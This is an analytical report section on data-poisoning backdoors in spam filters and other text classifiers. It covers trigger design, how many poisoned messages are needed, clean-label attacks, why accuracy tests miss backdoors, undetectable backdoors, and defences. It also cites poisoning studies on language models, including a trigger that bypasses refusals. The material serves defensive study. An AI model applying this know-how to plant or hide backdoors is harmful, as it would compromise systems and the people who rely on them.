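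Seddik and Seddik's derivation gives the classifier some help by pointing u along the trigger from the start. When they learned the direction through training instead, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum. Most of their tests on "image data" replaced the images with random points that had the same averages and spread, although a neural network showed the same ordering. The theory explains how poisoned labels can produce a detector, but its exponents don't transfer directly to email, where a word is either present or absent and has no adjustable strength.

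### Length, rarity and position

The closest equivalent of a stronger trigger in text is a longer one. Dai and Chen tested trigger sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words on their film-review classifier and poisoned between 50 and 500 of its 10,000 training reviews. They assumed an attacker who could change part of the training data but could not control the training. They also named spam filtering as a possible target. The table gives the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model labelled positive, averaged over five runs.

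| Poisoned reviews (share of all training reviews) | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The poisoned models' accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for the clean model. The trigger sentence's length mattered most when there were few poisoned reviews. With more than 200, the three trigger sentences worked about equally well.

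Some of the longest sentence's advantage may come from its wording rather than its length. The 5-word sentence states that the reviewer watched a 3D movie, and the longer ones add to it. The 15-word version includes "at the best cinema nearby", and a clean sentiment classifier treats "best" as positive. Dai and Chen don't report how often the clean model mislabelled reviews with each sentence, so their results don't rule this out.

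In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) studied single-word triggers in BERT before building a defence against them. They measured the smallest poison rate, as a share of all training texts, at which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. On film reviews with 0.5% poison, the trigger word "director" worked 99.56% of the time when its position was fixed and 22.85% of the time when its position varied. With varying positions, the attack needed nearly twice as much poison, about 1%, to pass 90%.

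"Director" is a common word in film reviews, so many clean reviews with both labels contain it, and these contradict the attacker's rule when BERT is trained. If the attacker always puts the word in the same position, such as at the start of the review, the trigger becomes a pattern that hardly any clean review contains, and this rarity makes it easy to learn. A fixed position would not help naive Bayes, which ignores position. The phrase in the 2023 experiment always came at the end of the message, which probably helped the network in the same way.

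Li and colleagues also varied how common the trigger word was. The minimum poison rate rose almost in a straight line, along or above

minimum poison rate = 0.15 + 0.092 × (share of training texts that contain the word)

The paper doesn't give units, but both shares must be percentages for the line to agree with its other results. A word that almost no review contains would need at least 0.15% poison, or about 64 reviews in the collection of 42,500. A word found in 10% of reviews would need at least 1.07%, or about 455 reviews.

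The naive Bayes mailbox behaves similarly. If one of the six words already appears in 1% of ham and 1% of spam, the 30 poisoned messages make it worth 1.0 instead of 2.1, because ordinary mail dilutes their effect.

Using a rare word as the trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. Many text classifiers replace very rare words with a single placeholder before training, which removes the trigger. A rare word that almost always appears with one label is also easy to find in the training data, and some detectors search for such words.

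In theory, too, rare words make better triggers. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed logistic regression and related linear classifiers, and found that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. A word that ordinary mail never uses is such a direction. Seddik and Seddik's formula supports this finding, because it measures the trigger relative to the noise, so the same trigger has more effect where the noise is small. Their text, however, states the opposite, that a smaller trigger is enough where the data already vary a lot.

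Flynn and colleagues also found that making the trigger more conspicuous in the training data can weaken the attack. When they strengthened the training trigger and kept the test trigger fixed, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell, both in their linear classifiers and in an image network. Once the poisoned examples are very easy to classify, their loss is close to zero and they stop influencing the weights. It is unclear what the equivalent of a stronger trigger would be when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

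### The number of poisoned messages or their share?

Most studies of poisoning report a poison rate, which suggests that an attacker needs more poison for a larger training set. Souly and colleagues tested this on language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

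Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text hardly mattered. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

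None of these models was a spam filter, or a classifier of any kind. There is a simple reason to expect something similar in a classifier, however. In the naive Bayes example, with k poisoned messages, H ham and S spam before the attack, each trigger word is likelier in ham by the factor

(k + 1)(S − k + 2) / (H + k + 2)

When k is small compared with S and H, this is close to (k + 1) × S/H. Collecting more mail in the same proportions leaves S/H unchanged, so the factor depends almost entirely on k. The table shows how much the six-word phrase adds to the log-odds in the original mailbox and in one ten times as large.

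| Poisoned messages | 1,000 ham, 300 spam | 10,000 ham, 3,000 spam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 15.8 | 17.3 |

Ten times as much clean mail doesn't dilute the phrase, because none of that mail contains its words. It does dilute a trigger whose words appear in ordinary messages. The word found in 1% of all mail, for example, is worth 1.0 in the small mailbox with 30 poisoned messages but only 0.2 in the large one. On this account, the number of poisoned messages an attacker needs should stay nearly constant as the data grow if clean data never contain the trigger, but should rise if the trigger is made of common words.

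Experiments on classifiers haven't settled whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Dai and Chen used 10,000 training reviews throughout, so their results fit either rule, as do the minimum rates that Li and colleagues measured. The theory doesn't settle it either. Seddik and Seddik present their result as the counterpart of the finding that the number needed stays constant, but their equations assume unlimited data and include only the poisoned fraction, π. Under their formula, putting the same number of poisoned examples in 20 times as much data requires a trigger about twice as strong.

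The closest evidence for a spam filter comes from a second set of experiments by Souly and colleagues, which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model released by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. This task is closer to classification, since the model in effect sorts requests into two kinds. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But most of the added examples were harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The equivalent for a spam filter would be to add large amounts of ham while keeping ordinary spam as scarce as the poisoned messages. A real mail collection would grow in both ham and ordinary spam, so the attack might need more poisoned messages.

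Later work found that adding clean data can weaken a backdoor when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed to plant it, but can have little effect above that minimum. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned examples to teach the language model Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model lost this behaviour when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. The minimum seemed to depend on batch size, the number of examples processed before each update to the model's weights. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of this behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

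How easily a model learns a trigger also depends on the planted behaviour. In its account of the constant-number study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complex than writing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports this for models that carry out tasks as agents. With 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training text poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. Those were single runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. A spam filter is an easy target in this respect, because changing a label from spam to ham is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be.

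The figure of 250 is therefore not a threshold for spam filters. The 2023 experiment probably used 73 poisoned messages, and 100 reviews were enough for Dai and Chen's longest trigger sentence. For a filter trained on a few thousand messages, 250 would be an unusually large attack. The constant-number result matters more to an organisation that trains on millions of messages and assumes the size of its collection protects it. Three hundred poisoned messages in three million are only 0.01%, but that percentage alone is no reason to think the backdoor would fail.

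### When every label is correct

All the attacks on classifiers described so far in this section rely on label flipping. Someone who reads a relabelled message can see that it is spam labelled "ham". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by putting the trigger phrase into messages that really are ham and leaving their labels alone. The phrase still appears only in ham in the training data, and the attacker later adds it to spam.

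For naive Bayes, this works slightly better than label flipping. If 30 of the original 1,000 ham messages contain the phrase, each of its words is 31/1,002 ÷ 1/302, or 9.3, times as likely in ham as in spam. Six such words add 13.4 to the log-odds of ham, compared with 12.6 under label flipping. The filter also catches ordinary spam as well as before, because no spam words appear in messages labelled ham.

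A neural network learns much less from the same messages. With the usual loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the network's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to the label. In the example at the start of this section, the network gave a relabelled spam message a 5% probability of being ham, so the error was 0.95. It already gives an ordinary ham message a 95% probability of being ham, so the error is 0.05, or 19 times smaller. Because the network can already predict the label from the rest of the message, learning the phrase reduces the loss very little.

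Clean-label attacks on text classifiers often need as much as ten times the poisoned data that label flipping needs, according to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023). But they are more likely to survive data cleaning and manual label checks, because the people checking find no wrong labels to correct.

*A Textual Clean-Label Backdoor Attack Strategy against Spam Detection* (Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar, 2021) tested clean-label poisoning on an LSTM that sorted text messages. The attack was meant for filters that keep retraining on newly collected messages. The abstract reports that specially made, correctly labelled messages could deceive the model "with a correct setting". This is evidence that the attack is possible on spam, but the abstract does not give the poison rate, the attack success rate, or a clean model's results on the same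 triggered messages.

An outsider might also be able to carry out clean-label poisoning, because it doesn't require access to the labels as label flipping does. They might only need to send legitimate mail, such as a newsletter, that recipients keep and the filter later trains on as correctly labelled ham. The main obstacle is then the larger amount of poison that a network needs.

### Kinds of text trigger

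The simplest trigger is one or a few words that the attacker inserts into the message. Any classifier that counts words can learn it. But an inserted word often doesn't fit its surroundings, so a reader may notice it.

A whole-sentence trigger can read naturally, like the remark about a 3D movie or a quotation at the end of an email. Naive Bayes learns the sentence as separate words, but a neural network can learn it as a unit. Most of the evidence on spam and on LSTMs concerns sentence triggers.

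A syntactic trigger is a grammatical construction, such as an opening clause that begins with "when" or "if", and the rest of the wording differs from message to message. A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as verse or the language of old Bible translations. A search for repeated text in the training data would find neither kind of trigger.

Naive Bayes could learn a trigger based on a grammatical construction or writing style only through individual words that happen to occur with it. The usual text cleaning would also remove much of the grammar before training. A pre-trained language model such as BERT is more likely to learn such a trigger because it usually receives the full text and already distinguishes many constructions and styles.

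Style triggers are also more common in ordinary email than an odd phrase. Legitimate senders often write "if" clauses, and by the reasoning above, ordinary spam that contains them should weaken the attacker's rule and require more poison. Part of a style trigger's apparent success may also come from the rewriting alone, as it did in Shen and colleagues' test with poetry.

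## Why accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor

In the acceptance test, the user compares a filter's accuracy on held-out mail with the target a*. For a filter F and n test messages x₁ to xₙ with correct labels z₁ to zₙ, the rule is

accept if (number of messages with F(xᵢ) = zᵢ) / n ≥ a*

The 2023 experiment used 761 test messages, so a filter could make up to 22 errors and still meet a 97% accuracy threshold. The backdoored filters made about 16 errors, so they would have passed.

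A good score on a random sample of the user's ordinary mail is evidence that the filter will do well on ordinary mail in general. Spam containing the attacker's phrase almost never appears in that mail until the attacker starts sending it, so the score is no evidence of how the filter will handle it.

A larger test set doesn't solve this. Suppose a share q of ordinary mail contains the phrase. The filter's accuracy on all ordinary mail is then

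a = (1 − q)·a₀ + q·a₁

where a₀ is its accuracy on messages without the phrase and a₁ its accuracy on messages with it. A backdoor that leaves a₀ unchanged can lower a by at most q, even if a₁ drops to zero. If one message in a million contains the phrase, the loss is at most 0.0001 percentage points. A user could test the filter on every ordinary message ever sent and find no bigger difference.

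Accuracy tests do catch cruder poisoning. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one on collaborative training, in which many users contribute to a shared model. In the earlier attack, poisoning 10% of the training data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed this attack because it affected ordinary examples of that class.

A backdoored filter can even score higher than a clean one if the test mail comes from the same tampered source as the training mail. Suppose a data supplier had added the phrase to 10% of the spam in the 2023 experiment's corpus and relabelled those messages as ham, and a company then set aside 15% of the corpus for testing. The test set would contain about 16 poisoned messages. The backdoored filter would label them ham, which would count as correct because it matches their false labels. A filter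 trained on untampered mail would label most of them spam and lose up to two percentage points of accuracy.

### The chance of meeting the trigger by accident

A test message lacks the phrase with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one of n messages contains it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in a million and 761 messages, P is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300. That value of q is an assumption, so the table also gives P for more common phrases.

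| Share of ordinary mail with the phrase | Chance that 761 test messages include it | Chance that the 157 spam messages among them include it | Messages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 15% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.3% | 1.6% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 3 million |

A backdoored filter labels a legitimate message containing the trigger phrase as ham, which is correct, so only spam containing the phrase produces an error. The chance that the phrase appears in the test's spam therefore matters more than the chance that it appears in any test message. The estimate for spam assumes that the phrase is equally common in spam and ham.

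Even that error would be easy to overlook, because it would lower the measured accuracy by 0.13 percentage points and appear among about 16 ordinary errors. To detect the backdoor, the user would have to read the missed spam and suspect the quotation at the end of one message.

The attacker also chooses the phrase, and therefore q. A phrase that never appears in ordinary mail is the least likely to turn up in a test and the easiest for the filter to learn.

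### Searching for the trigger

A user could search for the trigger phrase by adding candidate text to spam that the filter catches and checking whether the label changes. The filter in the 2023 experiment had a vocabulary of up to 17,470 words, which allows up to 17,470ᵐ sequences of m words. The times below assume that the filter can label 1,000 messages a second and that each candidate needs only one test message.

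| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 17,470 | 17 seconds |
| 2 words | about 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 3 words | about 5 × 10¹² | 170 years |
| 6 words | about 3 × 10²⁵ | 900 trillion years |

Ignoring word order would divide the six-word figure by at most 720, which is not enough to help. The joke verse in the experiment is about seven words long after text cleaning, so it would take even longer to find.

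These figures are for a blind search, in which a wrong guess doesn't help the defender choose the next one. A defender can usually do better. For example, the attacker may have picked a well-known quotation, and trying a million of those would take 17 minutes.

The filter's score also gives more information than its label. In the naive Bayes example of the previous section, each word of the six-word phrase added 2.1 to the log-odds of ham. A defender who tried every word once and recorded the score would see all six stand out after 17,470 trials. But a neural network might respond only when all six words are present, so testing words one at a time would not reveal them. It is unclear whether the filter in the 2023 experiment responds to the words singly or only together.

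A defender with access to the weights can use gradients, which measure how fast the ham score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. From one gradient calculation, the defender can estimate the effect of putting any word in the vocabulary at that position, then try the most promising words first. This method also fails if the score does not change until the whole phrase is present.

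Other methods examine the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input, and don't require guessing the trigger. Researchers have developed several for images. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) starts with a backdoored model, a small set of clean examples and the label the attacker wants. It retrains the model briefly and penalises changes that move the activations towards that label. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses directions in the activations to counter a backdoor while the model is running. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), an auditor who has neither the training data nor the trigger tries to work out which label the backdoor produces. For a spam filter, the defender can guess that label, since an attacker who wants to deliver spam needs it labelled ham.

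The search for a trigger narrows most when the defender has the training data. If each of the 3,553 training messages in the 2023 experiment had 200 words, together they would contain about 700,000 six-word sequences. If a backdoor was planted through the data, the trigger must be one of these sequences, and it probably occurs 73 times. A computer can count them all in seconds, but someone who has downloaded only the finished filter doesn't have the messages to count.

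### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would defeat all of these methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out customers, but this misses wrong decisions on rare profiles. A dishonest trainer could then sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

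A backdoor can be defined as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the classifier labels it differently. The alteration can differ from input to input, unlike a fixed trigger phrase.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from one that an agreed, honest training method would have produced. Let A be any test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The definition requires

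| Pr[A(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[A(honest) = 1] | to be negligible

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k, a security parameter comparable to the length of an encryption key. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. The test therefore raises alarms practically as often for honest classifiers as for backdoored ones.

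The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. In the weakest version, the tester sees only averages over ordinary data, such as accuracy. In the black-box version, the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester has the complete classifier, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for the black-box and white-box versions.

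Their black-box result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoor acts only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding one without the key would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does most of modern cryptography. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

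The white-box results cover two kinds of network in which the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The other proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis.

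| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable from outputs | yes | yes |
| Undetectable from weights | not proved, and inspection may reveal it | yes |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | lattice problems or sparse principal component analysis are hard |
| Others can copy the trick from examples | no | yes, from a single example |

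Michael Kim, one of the researchers, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the guarantee covers even detection methods "that could be developed in the future". It does so because the proof shows that any efficient test that recognised the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve efficiently. But the headline's claim about "any" algorithm is true only of the signature backdoor, and so only for someone who can't examine the model's weights.

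Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse whether someone without the key could do as well as the attacker. For the lattice-based backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as effective as those the key provides. The tampering would remain undetectable, but the key would give the attacker no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that backdoors in a class of deeper networks can be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power.

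### Why the proofs do not cover a simple phrase

The 2022 theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but not that all are. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that the filter learned from relabelled spam differs from the proven cases in several ways.

A phrase backdoor comes close to meeting only the weakest version of the definition. If two filters differ only on messages with the phrase, their average accuracy on ordinary mail differs by at most q, as shown above. The black-box version requires a proof that no efficient series of queries can find the phrase. No such proof exists for a filter trained on poisoned data, and if single words of the phrase change the score, a short series of queries is enough to find it.

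The white-box version is even less likely to hold. Training on 73 messages that share a sentence changes the weights, and analyzing those changes does not require solving a cryptographic problem. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors made by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable" in this sense, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of poisoning.

An attacker who uses a trigger phrase also exposes it, because every spam message that exploits the backdoor contains the phrase in plain text. A user can find it by comparing a few spam messages that the filter missed. With the signature backdoor, a defender could collect many altered inputs and still be unable to alter a new one so that it activates the backdoor.

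The signature backdoor also doesn't fit the BadNets situation, where the user specifies the network's structure, because it needs extra parts to check the signature. A user who compared the delivered network with the specification could notice them. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such specification to compare it with.

Finding a phrase backdoor is still not easy, but it is a practical problem. The solution depends on whether the defender has the model's outputs, weights or training data.

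### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a backdoor is present might still be able to make it harmless. The 2022 paper proposes one method, called smoothing, in which the defender runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the outputs. Two inputs that differ by much less than the random alterations then get nearly the same output, so a backdoor that depends on a tiny change stops working. But the defender has to assume a limit on the size of that change, and a trainer who knows the limit can exceed it. Adding a sentence to an email is already a large change, and random alterations strong enough to hide it would probably damage ordinary messages as well.

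Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which proposes removing backdoors without detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes germs. The paper describes a backdoor as a malicious choice among all the models that are accurate enough. The defence replaces that choice with a model, or a single prediction, that is essentially the same whichever accurate model the trainer supplied.

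The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 27 + 45 can avoid entering that sum, which may be a bad input, by picking a random number, say 61, and entering 27 + 61 (which gives 88) and 45 − 61 (which gives 84, modulo 100). Entering 88 + 84 then gives 72, the right answer. All three results are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are bad.

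The 2024 paper describes a similar method for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To estimate the output for a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary input. The defender runs the model on those two points and extrapolates from its outputs to x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. The model never receives x*, so a trigger in x* has no effect.

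The acceptance test can't reveal the backdoor, but it is still useful because the method requires the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a defender can check this with a modest random sample. The method assumes nothing else about the model, though it does assume that the correct labels follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

That assumption is the main obstacle for spam, because nobody has shown that the line between spam and ham is this simple. The linear method also needs inputs spread evenly over a continuous region, which emails are not, since no email lies halfway between an invoice and a lottery scam. The basic version also magnifies errors. With 17,470 word features, the theorem guarantees a result within 0.1 of the right output only if the suspect model is within about 0.0000003 of it on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues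 call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the defender judges one input at a time instead of the whole model. The attacker chooses an honest classifier, and an input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker makes a second classifier that gives the trigger a different label but agrees with the honest one on all but a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to say which.

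The defender uses the suspect classifier to label a sample of ordinary inputs, trains a new predictor on those labels, and compares the two on the input in question. Ordinary inputs rarely trigger the backdoor, so the new predictor doesn't learn it, and a disagreement is a warning sign. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. A linear filter with 17,470 word features has a VC dimension of 17,471. If the phrase occurs in one message in a million, ε times the VC dimension is about 0.017, so a defence looks possible in principle. Neural networks can have a much larger VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any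 type of classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn, but that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general programs of moderate size.

A company could try this by training a second spam filter on ordinary mail labeled by the borrowed one, then holding back messages on which the two disagree. The second filter should label spam with the trigger phrase as spam. Comparing the filters would also raise some false alarms, because two filters that are each wrong on 2% or 3% of ordinary mail will disagree on some of it. The proof doesn't guarantee success, since it requires a randomly chosen trigger and a spammer picks the phrase deliberately.

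## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a borrowed model on their own mail before they use it, and this might remove a backdoor they can't find. Neural networks lose old skills when they train on new data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If none of the new mail carries a false label, the rule that a certain phrase means ham might fade too. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's 2023 experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because they tested their filters straight after the poisoned training.

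### Why clean mail may leave the rule in place

Further training does not remove earlier messages from a naive Bayes filter's counts, and the counts do not depend on the order of the messages. Clean mail that arrives after the poisoning therefore has the same effect as clean mail that was there from the start. In the earlier example, even ten times as much clean mail did not weaken the phrase's effect.

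A rare phrase can have the same protection in a neural network. Take the unit h = max(0, n − 5), which is above zero only when all six words are present, and suppose it feeds the "ham" output through a weight v. With the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to v on one training message is

∂L/∂v = (p − y) × h

where p is the network's probability of ham and y is 1 for a ham label and 0 for a spam label. On clean mail h is zero, so the slope is zero and training leaves v alone. The weights leading into the unit don't move either. A million clean messages would leave this backdoor as it was, unless the training method also shrinks every weight a little at each step.

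Real networks are rarely so tidy. The weights that recognise the phrase may also process ordinary mail, and fine-tuning then changes them for reasons that have nothing to do with the phrase. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, express this conflict as a formula. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model labels triggered spam as ham, and L_FT the user's loss on clean mail. One step of fine-tuning changes the poisoning loss by

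L_P(θ − η∇L_FT(θ)) − L_P(θ) = −η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ) + terms of order η²

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight. The dot means to multiply the two slopes for each weight and add up the products.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. The poisoning loss has slopes of 3 and 1, and the user's loss has slopes of −1 and 1. Multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results gives −2, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the poisoning loss rises by about 0.02 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If the total were positive, training on clean mail would strengthen the backdoor. A weight that affects only the model's response to the trigger adds nothing to the total, because its slope on clean mail is zero. The formula covers a single small step, and the slopes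 change as the weights move, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested a mild form of retraining in 2017. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish ones, using only clean photographs. The user keeps the layers that extract visual features and trains new final layers that use those features to sort Swedish signs into five kinds.

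| Average accuracy on Swedish signs (%) | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Network adapted from an honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Network adapted from the backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points. This effect is clear but much weaker than before the retraining. The US network was apparently the one that Gu and colleagues had trained to mislabel signs at random, and it correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the sticker.

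The backdoor survived but weakened because of how the user retrained the network. The user kept the layers containing the neurons that respond to the sticker, so retraining couldn't change those neurons, but replaced the layers that linked them to a wrong label. The new layers were never trained on signs with the sticker, so their response to it was accidental. Gu and colleagues enlarged the effect by amplifying the trigger neurons in the test described earlier. In one version, accuracy was 49.7% on signs with the sticker and 71.3% on clean signs, 1.4 points below that of a network without the backdoor.

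An accidental error is less useful to a spammer than to someone who only wants a network to fail, because the spammer needs the filter to treat the phrase as a sign of ham. A newly trained final layer might just as easily treat it as a sign of spam.

### Spam filters built on BERT

Kurita and colleagues studied a more thorough retraining, in which the user fine-tunes every weight of BERT. The attacker poisons BERT and publishes it, and the user then trains it on clean mail from the Enron collection. In one setting the attacker has the same Enron mail, and in the other only Ling-Spam, the smaller collection of academic mail. The triggers were five short strings of letters that rarely appear in books.

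The researchers compared three ways of poisoning the model. The basic method, which they call BadNet, trains BERT on triggered texts with false labels and doesn't account for later fine-tuning. RIPPLe is also designed to reduce the conflict described by the formula. RIPPLES does the same but starts from more favourable values for the trigger words.

They measured performance on ordinary mail by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for spam and ham. The F1 score for a label combines the share of messages with that label that the filter finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label.

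| Attacker's data | Method | Triggered spam labelled ham (%) | Macro F1 on clean mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | None | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Enron, same as the user's | BadNet | 97.1 | 41.0 |
| Enron, same as the user's | RIPPLe | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Enron, same as the user's | RIPPLES | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Ling-Spam, as a substitute | BadNet | 97.3 | 41.0 |
| Ling-Spam, as a substitute | RIPPLe | 24.5 | 68.1 |
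| Ling-Spam, as a substitute | RIPPLES | 60.5 | 68.8 |

The basic method, BadNet, produced broken filters, although it seems to do best. A filter that labels every message ham gets a macro F1 of 33 if half the mail is spam and 41 if 30% of it is. Both BadNet filters scored 41.0, so they probably labelled nearly everything ham, with or without a trigger, and any acceptance test would have rejected them. The same goes for the two filters poisoned with RIPPLe and RIPPLES on Ling-Spam, which scored about 30 points below the unpoisoned one.

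By contrast, RIPPLe with the Enron data produced a filter that worked well on ordinary mail but had no working backdoor, since it missed no more triggered spam than the honest model did. Of the six attacks, only RIPPLES with the user's own data was dangerous. It got 57.8% of triggered spam through and lowered F1 by 0.2 points. An attacker might well have the right data if the user trains on a public collection, but is unlikely to have it if the user trains on a company's private mail. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their best method can succeed up to 100% of the time without the user's data, which is true of their tests on film reviews and offensive posts but not of those on spam.

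Spam detection was the hardest of the three tasks to attack. With the user's data, RIPPLES succeeded on 100% of both the film reviews and the offensive posts. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the attack works less well on spam because the trigger has to outweigh obvious signs of spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

The triggers in the spam test were also easy to notice. The Enron texts averaged 328 words, and the researchers put 30 trigger words into each, or about one for every 11 words of the original. Many of these texts are chains of several emails, so each email in a chain would contain fewer, but a spammer with a single message of that length would have to scatter 30 nonsense words through it. The density was about the same in the other tasks, with one trigger word in sentences averaging 11 words and three in posts averaging 32, so a lower density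 can't explain why spam was harder.

### A second test, with one trigger per message

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, ran similar tests on the same two mail collections. They used one trigger per message and set the learning rate for the user's fine-tuning two and a half times as high. Besides BadNet and RIPPLe, they tried a "layerwise" method that poisons the lower layers of BERT as well as the upper ones, and a version of it that uses a pair of words as the trigger. The figures are the percentage of triggered spam that the fine-tuned filter labelled ham.

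| User's mail | Attacker's mail | Honest model | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, word pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

All of these filters would have passed an acceptance test, because their F1 scores on clean mail were within 0.8 points of the unpoisoned model's. BadNet had ruined the filter in the 2020 study but did not do so here. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data more evenly when they planted the backdoor, although they don't discuss the difference.

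The attacker's choice of data mattered greatly. When the user trained on Enron mail and the attacker had only Ling-Spam, fine-tuning erased the single-word backdoors almost completely. Even when the attacker had mail from the same collection as the user, backdoors weakened more on Enron than on Ling-Spam. One possible reason is that Enron is much larger, so the same number of passes through it probably meant many more weight updates. Neither study tested this by varying the amount of clean mail.

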